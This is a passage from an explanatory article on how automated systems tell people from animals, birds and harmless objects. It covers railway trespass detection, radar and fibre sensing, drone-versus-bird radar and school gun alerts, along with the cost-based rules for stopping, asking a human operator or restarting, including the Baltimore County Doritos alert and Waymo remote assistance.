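Either way, most of those correct detections were presumably of authorized workers. Workers on foot may also be easier to detect than a passenger who has fallen. Since SecurityInfoWatch reports that moving trains were the main cause of false alarms, the trial provides little evidence about animals.

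An outdoor system in Brunswick, Maine, performed much worse. In January 2016, researchers from the US Department of Transportation connected cameras beside the railway to the local police dispatch centre. Baron and daSilva (2020), in *Trespasser Detection Systems on Railroad Rights-of-Way*, report that the motion detection software raised numerous false alarms. The cameras adjusted their apertures every few minutes, and the software registered the change in brightness as movement. The camera poles also swayed in the wind, and plants grew into the monitored areas.

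The researchers then installed passive infrared sensors at one site, but these also raised false alarms at least several times an hour. Temporary cameras had earlier recorded about 1.5 trespassers a day there. If "several" means three, the site had at least 72 false alarms a day, and at most about one alarm in 49 was for a person.

The false alarms led the dispatchers to mute the alarms. The police still responded quickly when a dispatcher saw a trespasser on the live video, but a real alarm would go unnoticed if no dispatcher was looking at the screen.

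An earlier trial in Pittsford, New York, sent its alarms to a private security company, whose staff warned people off a railway bridge through loudspeakers. Baron and daSilva say some of those people got off the tracks moments before a train passed. They also thought private security staff tolerated false alarms better than police dispatchers did.

Newer software recognises people instead of reacting to any movement. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *CCTV and other detection systems* summarises a Rutgers University project that ran such software on more than 27,000 hours of live video and 1,176 hours of recordings from 11 places. The software found over 29,000 trespassing events, and the researchers checked every one.

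Checking each detection reveals the false alarms but not the people the software missed. To find all of them, someone would have to watch the video, which would take about 14 years at 2,000 hours a year. The events were also spread very unevenly across locations. One level crossing in New Jersey accounted for 21,202 of them, so overall accuracy would depend heavily on how well the software worked there.

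*Smart Railway Obstruction Detection System using IoT and Computer Vision* (2026) reports a small field trial in a forested, partly outdoor setting in March 2026. The system correctly identified all 97 events in which motion triggered it: 42 people, 15 animals such as cattle and horses, 8 elephants, 12 obstructions such as fallen branches, and 20 harmless background events.

With 42 people and no mistakes, we can be 95% confident only that the software recognises at least 93% of the people who trigger the motion sensor. The 97 events leave out anyone who passed without triggering it. The description of the trial also gives its length as one week but its dates as 7 to 25 March. Still, the design suits a railway, because the system treats cows as dangerous too, so confusing one with a person would still produce a warning.

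### Radar and optical fibre

In 2019, Los Angeles's transit agency tested a radar system at Civic Center station over several nights while an outside testing company observed (Sutton and Bernshteyn, 2021, *Platform Track Intrusion Detection System Evaluation*). A row of transmitters on one side of the track faces a row of receivers on the other, and a falling object interrupts the signal between them. Software filters out trains and other unwanted detections.

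| Test | Alarms |
|---|---|
| Person walking along the track | 60 of 60 |
| Cardboard figure in overalls, dropped from the platform | 60 of 60 |
| Backpack, tool bag, ball, medium box or warning cone | 60 of 60 for each |
| Large cardboard box | 60 of 62 |
| Black handbag-style bag | 60 of 65 |
| Coffee cup, hat or drinks can | 0 of 60 for each |

The system also raised no false alarms. It ignored the cup, hat and can, which is a good sign because SkyTrain's pressure plates can trip when a train passes over a can. But the researchers tested no animals. Although a pigeon is about as small as those objects, it is mostly water and moves differently, so the system might not ignore it.

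The seven misses are odd because the system detected a medium box every time but not a large one. Sutton and Bernshteyn couldn't explain this, and nobody from the manufacturer was there to ask. The 60 walking tests came from only 10 walks through six zones, so they are weaker evidence than 60 separate walks would be. The Federal Transit Administration's *Platform Track Intrusion Detection System Evaluation* suggests in its summary that the system could be ready to use "after adjusting expectations related to false negatives". That may be reasonable for an agency that only wants to detect people, but the agency would need tests with more varied bodies, including small children.

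Optical fibre can cover much longer distances. A device sends light pulses down the fibre, and tiny irregularities in the glass scatter some of the light back. Light scattered 5 kilometres away returns after about 50 millionths of a second, and the delay shows where it came from. *Intelligent Travel Activity Monitoring* (2025) explains that a footstep strains the fibre, changing its length and refractive index, which shifts the phase of the returning light. If a step stretches part of the fibre by 10 nanometres, the extra length alone lengthens the light's round trip by about 2% of a typical wavelength.

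The software then has to work out what caused the vibration from a signal that varies with how the fibre is installed. *DUPLE* (2025) compares fibre on a barbed wire fence with fibre on a railing topped with spiral wire, and finds that people climbing them produce different signals. A classifier trained on one fence may therefore do badly on another. The only categories in those two recordings are background, climbing, rain, and smashing or impact, so the classifier would have to put a raccoon on the fence in one of these, as with the kangaroo in the earlier example.

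A better test would measure both nuisance alarms and missed threats. *SagnacAssisted Enhanced OTDR for Distributed Acoustic Sensing* (2026) sets out a benchmark for 10 kilometres of fibre that scores software on both. It makes harmless events much more common than threats, as they are in practice.

Some field trials measure neither false alerts nor missed detections. *ZoionNET* (2026) describes sensors that warn villagers when elephants approach their crops. The trial showed that alerts could travel from a sensor to a phone, but the researchers collected no data on false alerts. A person walking past could set off a false alert in this system, and missing an elephant could be deadly.

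### Telling birds from drones

On 26 December 2022, five North Korean drones flew into South Korea, and the military failed to shoot any of them down. The next day it mistook birds for more drones and sent up fighter jets and attack helicopters, and officials in Ganghwa, a county near the border, warned residents by text message. In January the military admitted that one of the five drones had entered the no-fly zone around the president's office in Seoul. Radar had picked up part of its flight, but the operators hadn't recognised it as a drone.

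Small drones are hard to tell from birds because they can return radar echoes of similar strength and fly at similar speeds. Their moving parts are much easier to tell apart. When an object moves towards or away from a radar, the frequency of its echo changes by an amount called the Doppler shift:

frequency shift = 2 × speed ÷ wavelength

For a radar with a wavelength of 3 centimetres, a bird and a drone that both approach at 15 metres a second produce the same frequency shift of 1,000 hertz. But if the drone has rotors with a radius of 12 centimetres that turn 100 times a second, the blade tips move at about 75 metres a second and add shifts of up to 5,000 hertz in both directions as they swing towards and away from the radar. A two-bladed rotor also produces about 200 flashes a second, one each time a blade is side-on to the radar.

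A bird's wings move much more slowly. If 30-centimetre wings beat six times a second through a quarter of a circle, their tips reach about 9 metres a second. That adds a shift of at most 600 hertz, with six beats a second instead of 200 flashes. Engineers call these extra shifts micro-Doppler.

Rahman and Robertson (2018), in *Radar micro-Doppler signatures of drones and birds at K-band and W-band*, recorded three drone models and four bird species with two radars. The micro-Doppler patterns of drones and birds were clearly different at both frequencies. This supports the physical basis for telling them apart, but seven kinds of target are too few to show how often a radar would be wrong over a busy coast.

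The radar doesn't always detect rotors or wingbeats. Rotor blades are small, and an echo becomes 16 times weaker when the distance doubles, so the radar may lose the blades while it can still detect the body. If it points straight along a rotor's axis, the blades move across its view instead of towards it, and the extra shift nearly disappears. A scanning radar that points at the target for only a fiftieth of a second would record about four blade flashes but only an eighth of a wingbeat. A gliding gull doesn't beat its wings at all. It is therefore safest to classify an object with no rotor signal as unidentified rather than as a bird.

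Another feature that birds lack is a radio link. In 95 test flights, Sandia combined each of three radars with a receiver that listens for radio signals from drones. Russell gives these results in the 2026 slides:

| Radar | Flights detected alone | Flights detected with the receiver | Nuisance alarms a day alone | Nuisance alarms a day with the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magos | 23% | 42% | 60 | 2 |
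| EchoGuard | 54% | 67% | 509 | 4 |
| EchoShield | 80% | 88% | 33 | 2 |

The receiver alone detected 25% of the flights and raised no nuisance alarms. If either sensor could raise the alarm and the receiver's misses were independent of the radars', the radar-receiver pairs would have detected 42%, 66% and 85% of flights, almost the same as the measured rates. But that rule would have kept all of the radars' nuisance alarms. The actual system removed more than 90% of them, evidently in large part by judging how objects move.

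Nuisance alarms fell from 60 a day to 2, but Russell doesn't separate birds from other causes of those alarms, so the test doesn't show how well the system handles birds. The drop could also mislead a site's operators, because even the best pair missed about one flight in eight, and the worst missed more than half.

### What a filter can hide

If a person and an animal give the same reading, a filter that discards the animal will discard the person too.

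Suppose the invented fence gets a filter that rejects 99% of animal alarms and 4% of alarms caused by people. The staff would see animal alarms fall from 365 a year to about 4. The share of intruders detected would also fall, from 95% to 0.95 × 0.96 = 91.2%, but the staff would have no way to see this because they can't tell a discarded alarm from no alarm.

An acceptable average can also hide a high rejection rate for one group of people. If one in 20 people on a railway line is a small child, and the filter rejects 60% of the children but 1% of the adults, it rejects only about 4% of people overall.

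A trial has to report misses as well as the drop in alarms, because an unplugged sensor would also raise no nuisance alarms. *Statistical process control tools help improve intrusion detection and assessment systems* (1996), a paper about alarms at the Y-12 weapons plant, where activists later broke in, already defined quality as a high probability of detection together with low rates of false and nuisance alarms.

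Misses are hard to count because intruders are rare and the ones who escape detection leave no record. A site with one intruder a year would need 30 years without a miss to show with 95% confidence that it detects at least 90% of them, and its staff would have to know about all 30 intruders. Engineers therefore stage intrusions. Detecting all 30 staged intrusions would show the same thing, but showing a detection rate of at least 99% with the same confidence takes 299 attempts without a miss, and 99.9% takes 2,995.

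According to *Topical Report for DMA* (Horowitz, 2026), current guidance for American nuclear plants recommends running the 30-attempt test at the weakest point of each segment, using the approach most likely to succeed there. The system should detect anyone who weighs at least 35 kilograms, whether they walk, run, crawl, jump or roll.

Plants can also test once a week and count the year as a pass if at least 50 of the 52 tests succeed. A sensor that detects only 90% of people would pass about one year in ten.

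Staged tests cover only the behaviour testers think of. A separate assessment of the Sandia system's vulnerabilities was due in June 2026. That assessment matters more than another count of nuisance alarms because a determined intruder won't behave like an average tester.

Staff can also check a random sample of the alarms that a filter discards, but the sample must be large. If people caused five of 10,000 discarded alarms, a random check of 500 would have a 77% chance of missing all five. This method also can't detect people who never tripped the sensor.

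Where trespassers are common, a separate camera that records continuously can show how many the system misses. Baron and daSilva used temporary cameras in Brunswick to choose where to put their equipment, but they didn't report a miss rate for the finished system. At 1.5 trespassers a day, a temporary camera running alongside it for three weeks would have recorded about 30 people to check against the alarms.

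## What should the system do when it is unsure, and who may overrule it?

When a system can't tell whether it has detected a person or an animal, it needs a rule for how likely a person must be before it stops a train or brakes a car.

### The cost of each mistake

Write p for the probability that a person is in danger, C_stop for the cost of a needless stop and C_miss for the cost of a miss. A stop is needless with probability 1 − p, so stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_stop. Carrying on has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Stopping is therefore better when:

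p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_stop

Collecting the terms that contain p gives:

p > C_stop ÷ (C_stop + C_miss)

If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the train should stop whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 1 ÷ 10,001, or about 0.01%. It should therefore stop even if 99.9% of such alarms are for pigeons. Software that picks the more likely of two labels uses a threshold of 50%, which makes sense only if both mistakes are equally bad.

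Hard braking can injure people, which makes a stop more costly. In this invented example, a delay costs 1 unit, a broken arm 300 and a death 10,000:

| Harm from a hard stop | Average cost | Stop if the chance of a person is above |
|---|---|---|
| Delay only | 1 | 0.01% |
| Delay and a 1% chance of a broken arm | 4 | 0.04% |
| Delay and a 0.1% chance of a death | 11 | 0.11% |
| Delay and a 1% chance of a death | 101 | 1.0% |

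By the earlier rough estimate, one SkyTrain alarm in 44, or 2.3%, is caused by a person. That is above every threshold in the table, so injuries at these rates would not change the case for stopping.

The formula favours stopping slightly too much, because passengers also fall when the train brakes for a real person. This hardly affects the table, but it matters if stopping is very dangerous. If a hard stop were certain to kill someone, the train would stop under the formula whenever the chance of a person was above 50%, although stopping could never save more people than it killed. Braking may also come too late, and if it saves only half the people on the track, the 0.01% threshold doubles to 0.02%.

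A bigger problem is that nobody knows p exactly. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that the best possible rule needs exact probabilities, which are impossible to get in practice. Very small probabilities are especially hard to check. To be 95% confident that people cause fewer than 0.01% of a certain kind of alarm, engineers would need about 30,000 alarms of that kind, none caused by a person. A classifier's estimate of 0.005% is therefore a poor reason to cancel a stop unless tests on that scale support it.

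### When is there time to ask a person?

The system can also pass the decision to a human. Computer scientists call this the reject option, because the classifier declines to choose a label. In 1970, C. K. Chow published the best rule for when to use it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two labels when both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and c for asking, the classifier should ask whenever p is between c and 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it decides alone only when one label has a probability above 80%.

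When a miss is much worse than a needless stop, the range of probabilities in which the system should ask an operator shifts. Suppose a needless stop counts as 1 unit of harm, a miss as 10,000 and taking a few seconds of an operator's attention as 0.1. If the operator always answers correctly and in time, asking does the least expected harm whenever the chance of a person is between 0.001% and 90%.

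But the train may get too close while the operator is looking. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a form of Chow's rule in which the cost of asking varies from case to case, and on a railway it rises as the train approaches. If q is the chance that waiting makes it too late to save a person, asking costs 0.1 + q × 10,000 × p. The range in which it is worthwhile then shrinks quickly:

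| Chance that waiting is too long (q) | Carry on below | Ask a person | Stop above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% | 0.001% to 90% | 90% |
| 1% | 0.001% | 0.001% to 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 0.0011% | 0.0011% to 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 90% or more | 0.01% | Never | 0.01% |

A train travelling at 80 kilometres an hour and braking at 1.3 metres per second squared needs about 190 metres and 17 seconds to stop. If someone is on the track 250 metres ahead, the train can travel only 60 metres, or 2.7 seconds, before it must brake. An operator would hardly have time to open the camera image, let alone judge it, so the train has to brake before the operator responds. The operator can help only with what happens after that.

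Asking for help also depends on the software detecting that it needs it. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives one version of the theory, in which the best rule for when to ask depends on how far the classifier's probabilities are from the true ones. The classifier should therefore ask about the animals it is most wrong about, but it can be confident about those too, as the kangaroo example showed.

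### Slowing down and looking again

A train has useful options between full speed and an emergency stop. It can slow gently while its sensors take more readings or an operator checks a camera, then brake hard if the object still seems likely enough to be a person.

If the operator needs 10 seconds to check a detection, a train that continues at 80 kilometres an hour covers 222 metres in that time and needs another 190 to stop, for a total of 412. If the train slows by 0.5 metres per second squared while the operator looks, it covers 197 metres, is down to 62 kilometres an hour, and needs another 114 metres to stop, which shortens the total by about 100 metres. If the operator sees a pigeon and the train speeds up again at the same rate, it loses just over two seconds.

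Slowing gently does little harm, so it is justified at a much lower probability of danger than an emergency stop. But it works only if the sensors detect the object far enough ahead. A car on a straight road may have plenty of room to slow down first when it detects a deer, while a sensor at a station can trip when the train is already arriving.

### When stopping is dangerous

A stopped metro train is fairly safe, at least for a few minutes, because the signalling keeps the next train away. A car that stops on a motorway has no such protection. A driver approaching at 110 kilometres an hour, who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 110 metres to stop, plus the distance travelled before realising that the car ahead isn't moving.

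On a freeway, a better default is usually to slow down and leave the road. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that if nobody answers a truck's request for help, the truck would make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's reply to Markey describes a tool for a car that has stopped in a fast lane next to the shoulder. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move off the road at 2 miles an hour. At that speed, covering 15 metres takes about 17 seconds. By February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

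Pulling over can be the wrong choice too. In 2023, a Cruise car dragged a woman 20 feet while pulling over with her underneath. After a collision, a car should stay where it is until it has confirmed that nobody is under it, even if it blocks a lane.

Stopped cars can also endanger people elsewhere. The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) describes a letter that NHTSA sent to developers in July 2026 about driverless cars entering emergency scenes and blocking ambulances and firefighters. If a car stops for a dog in front of a fire station, holding up the firefighters may do far more harm than delaying the passenger by a few minutes.

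A train can be stopped when a system is unsure, but an armed response has no equally safe default. If police can't tell whether a student has a gun, the safest default is to withhold force while they take cover and look again, but this doesn't stop a real gunman. In January 2025, a 17-year-old at Antioch High School in Nashville killed another student and himself. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) reports that the school's gun-detection software missed his pistol because it was out of view of the cameras running the software. He fired 10 shots in 17 seconds, so a one-minute human review would have come too late unless a camera had shown the gun earlier.

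Missing a gun is so dangerous that the software should send doubtful pictures to a reviewer. A review takes a minute, while pointing a gun at a teenager could kill them, so each action needs its own threshold. The threshold for using force should be by far the highest.

### What the standards ask

IEC 62267, the international safety standard for driverless urban railways, covers the jobs a driver would otherwise do, including watching the track. A railway can use barriers to keep people off the track, equipment that detects them and stops the train, or both. The standard leaves the choice to a hazard analysis for each railway, so it sets no universal limit on stops for birds.

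ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm from road vehicles caused by the limits of their design or by foreseeable misuse, rather than by a fault. Examples are a camera system that can't recognise a kangaroo at night and one that brakes hard for a shadow. Manufacturers have to look for the conditions that trigger such behaviour, including ones they don't yet know about, and show that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. The standard therefore treats both misses and needless stops as hazards, but it doesn't specify how bad each error is, which the decision rule needs.

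SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, also defines a "minimal risk condition" as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. According to a footnote in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a vehicle at Level 4, the level Waymo claims, must stop safely by itself. It may stop on the shoulder or, if it can't get there, in a lane.

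UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, comes closer to a graded response. It limits deceleration in an ordinary "minimum risk manoeuvre" to 4 metres per second squared, except for very short periods, but allows harder braking when a collision is imminent.

### The cancelled alert in Baltimore County

A human override works only if the reviewer has good evidence, enough time and the power to cancel the action, and everyone who might act learns of the decision. At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, reviewers cancelled a mistaken gun alert within about two minutes, but police still came.

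The alert, on 20 October 2025, came from software made by Omnilert, the company whose system was also in use at Antioch. It searches video from the county's school cameras for guns. The student it flagged, Taki Allen, had been holding a bag of Doritos. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The software sends an alert |
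| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police liaison review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives to look for a "suspicious person with a weapon" |

Officers approached with guns drawn, detained four students and found no gun. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag for gun* places the reviewers' cancellation of the alert after the search, but the official timeline puts it 17 minutes before police arrived.

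The Banner reports on an investigation by Maryland's inspector general for education. The alert had gone to 15 people, 10 of them from the police. The principal opened it from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the picture. The cancellation came as another text, and the inspector general found that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook it. The principal noticed it only after police had cleared the school grounds.

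The students allege instead in their lawsuit that the principal overrode the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips for gun*. The district needs clearer rules about who may send police if she did so knowingly, or a better way of showing cancellations if she never saw it. The district's rules already gave the decision to its central safety staff and sent alerts to principals only for their information, but nothing stopped a principal from calling an officer.

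As with the Duluth bear in 1962, the alert also reached the people responding without its original uncertainty. Omnilert had sent a picture for review, but the first officer came for a report of a person with a weapon. The lawsuit claims that the officers had the picture and didn't look at it before drawing their guns.

Accounts differ on what fooled the software. The inspector general attributed the alert to the position, angle and movement of Allen's hand, and found no sign of racial bias. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag, among other things. Allen is Black, and his grandfather and his lawyer doubt that people would have treated a white student the same way. A program that doesn't use race as an input could still make more mistakes about some groups, and checking for that would require comparing error rates between groups.

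The inspector general recommended more training, a review of how many people receive alerts, and having staff use Omnilert's app so that everyone sees the same thing. The last two seem most useful because they don't rely on a worried principal remembering their training. A cancellation should also appear on top of the original picture, and a police dispatcher should be able to check an alert's status before sending anyone.

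The district could go further and alert principals only after the reviewers have confirmed the threat. At Kenwood, this would have prevented the call to the police. In a real shooting, though, the principal would have a minute or two less to lock the doors.

Omnilert said afterwards that a cancelled alert "must stay canceled". That is too strict, because reviewers can also mistake a real gun for a harmless object. Someone at the school with better evidence needs a way to reopen the case, starting with a call to the people who closed it.

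Reviewers probably need that protection from their own mistakes. The students' lawyer says the county gets 12 false alerts a day. The inspector general found that fewer than 1% of alerts required contacting the police. Reviewers who cancel alerts that often may come to expect harmless objects, as the guards at Y-12 may have come to expect squirrels.

### How well do people supervise machines?

People are often poor at watching a machine that rarely fails. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Participants in a flight simulation had to steer and manage fuel while an automated system looked for engine faults. They caught about 82% of the faults the system missed when its reliability varied, but only about 33% when its reliability stayed constant. They did much better when watching for faults was their only task.

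People who use a warning system can also learn to wait for its warnings. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared students who flew a simulated aircraft with and without an automated aid. When the aid failed to report certain events, students using it responded correctly to only 59% of them, although the instruments still showed the events. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of the same events. Some students also followed the aid's wrong advice when reliable instruments contradicted it.

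Supervision is harder when there is little time. In *"Take Over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?* (2013), Gold and colleagues asked drivers in a simulator to take over from an automated car. Drivers given five seconds reacted sooner than those given seven, but generally made worse decisions.

These were simulations, and professional operators may do better with training. Still, the results are a good reason not to rely on someone watching dozens of screens to intervene at the last moment. A more sensible system would put the vehicle in a safe state first, then send the operator a specific question.

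### Remote assistance for driverless cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 remote assistance agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. The agents don't watch the cars continuously. When a situation is ambiguous, the car asks an agent for advice, which it can reject. An answer takes seconds on average, and the car often resolves the question itself before the answer arrives.

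Waymo's reply to Markey says that these requests are not meant for avoiding collisions. Waiting a few seconds for an answer would take far too long, since a car at 30 miles an hour travels 67 metres in five seconds. If a child or a dog runs into the road, the car has to respond without help.

Markey had questioned seven companies, and his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, says all of them refused to disclose how often their cars receive help. Waymo's 70 agents could answer at most about 1.4 million 30-second requests a week, or one for every three miles its cars drive, but the real number may be far lower.

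Markey's office also criticised delays in the connection between cars and agents. The average one-way delay ranged from about 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and the office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla's agents can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour, and at that speed the car moves 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. The delay matters much less when an agent is checking a picture from a stationary car, because looking at the picture takes far longer than the delay.

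One such question got a wrong answer in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" and an agent in Michigan answered "No". The car then drove past while children were boarding, but nobody was hurt.

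The agent overruled the car after it had already chosen the safe action. Since the agent was in the United States, Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines can't explain the mistake. The NTSB doesn't say what the agent could see. Several human drivers had also passed the bus, which may have made passing seem allowed.

The companies told Markey that their cars would reject dangerous advice. That safeguard works when the car has evidence against the advice, such as a cyclist detected on the route an agent suggests, but it is much weaker when the car requests help because it can't interpret its sensor data. The car in Austin sent a query about whether the signals were active, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

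Requiring two agents to agree before the car drives on could help, but both may well make the same mistake if they use the same poor image. Either agent should be able to keep the car stopped.

Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the car and its remote helper should be judged on whether they are acceptably safe together. This is a better test than counting how often people help, because a car that often requests help and gets good answers may be safer than one that rarely requests it. Companies could check the helpers' answers by sending them recorded cases with known outcomes, including rare cases. Waymo says it measures whether helpers answer correctly and how long they take, though pressure to answer quickly could make them less careful.

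Agents can't help with hazards that the car doesn't recognise as a problem. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways because they had repeatedly entered construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. If the software classified the closed road as open, nothing would have triggered a request for an agent's help.

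Remote help can also run short when many cars need it at once. CBS News mentions that Waymo cars shut down in San Francisco during a power cut. If 1,000 cars requested help at the same time and each request took 10 seconds to answer, 70 agents would need nearly two and a half minutes to answer them all.

### Should someone be able to restart a stopped system remotely?

The main argument for remote restarts is that long stops are dangerous too. On SkyTrain, an operator with a clear camera view might check the track in under a minute, before an attendant could get there and before passengers decide to get out and walk. On a road, a remote agent can help clear the way for an ambulance. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, an agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

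The main argument against letting an operator overrule a stop is that the operator can see only what the cameras show. Someone may be lying under the train or behind a pillar, just as KitKat the cat was out of sight under the Waymo car. Operators also know that most stops are for harmless things, and they may feel pressure to get traffic moving.

Two invented figures for SkyTrain illustrate the risk of an operator overlooking someone. If one alarm in 44 is for a person who is still there when the operator checks, and the operator overlooks 2% of these people, one alarm in 2,200 would end with a train restarting towards someone. At the 2014 rate of about 450 alarms a month, that would happen about once every five months. An attendant on the platform could also overlook someone, but probably less often.

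Restarting slowly would reduce the danger. At 5 kilometres an hour, a train that brakes at 1.3 metres per second squared stops in less than a metre. But a driverless train needs something at the front to detect the person, and even a slow train can crush someone who is trapped.

Remote restarts are reasonable where cameras show the whole danger area, including under the vehicle, clearly enough to reveal a small child lying down. If any part of that area is hidden, someone should go and look. California's new law, SB 1246, will require companies to have "local incident technicians" for driverless cars from July 2028. These technicians could check under a car when a remote agent can't, but this would help only if they arrive before the stopped car becomes the greater danger.
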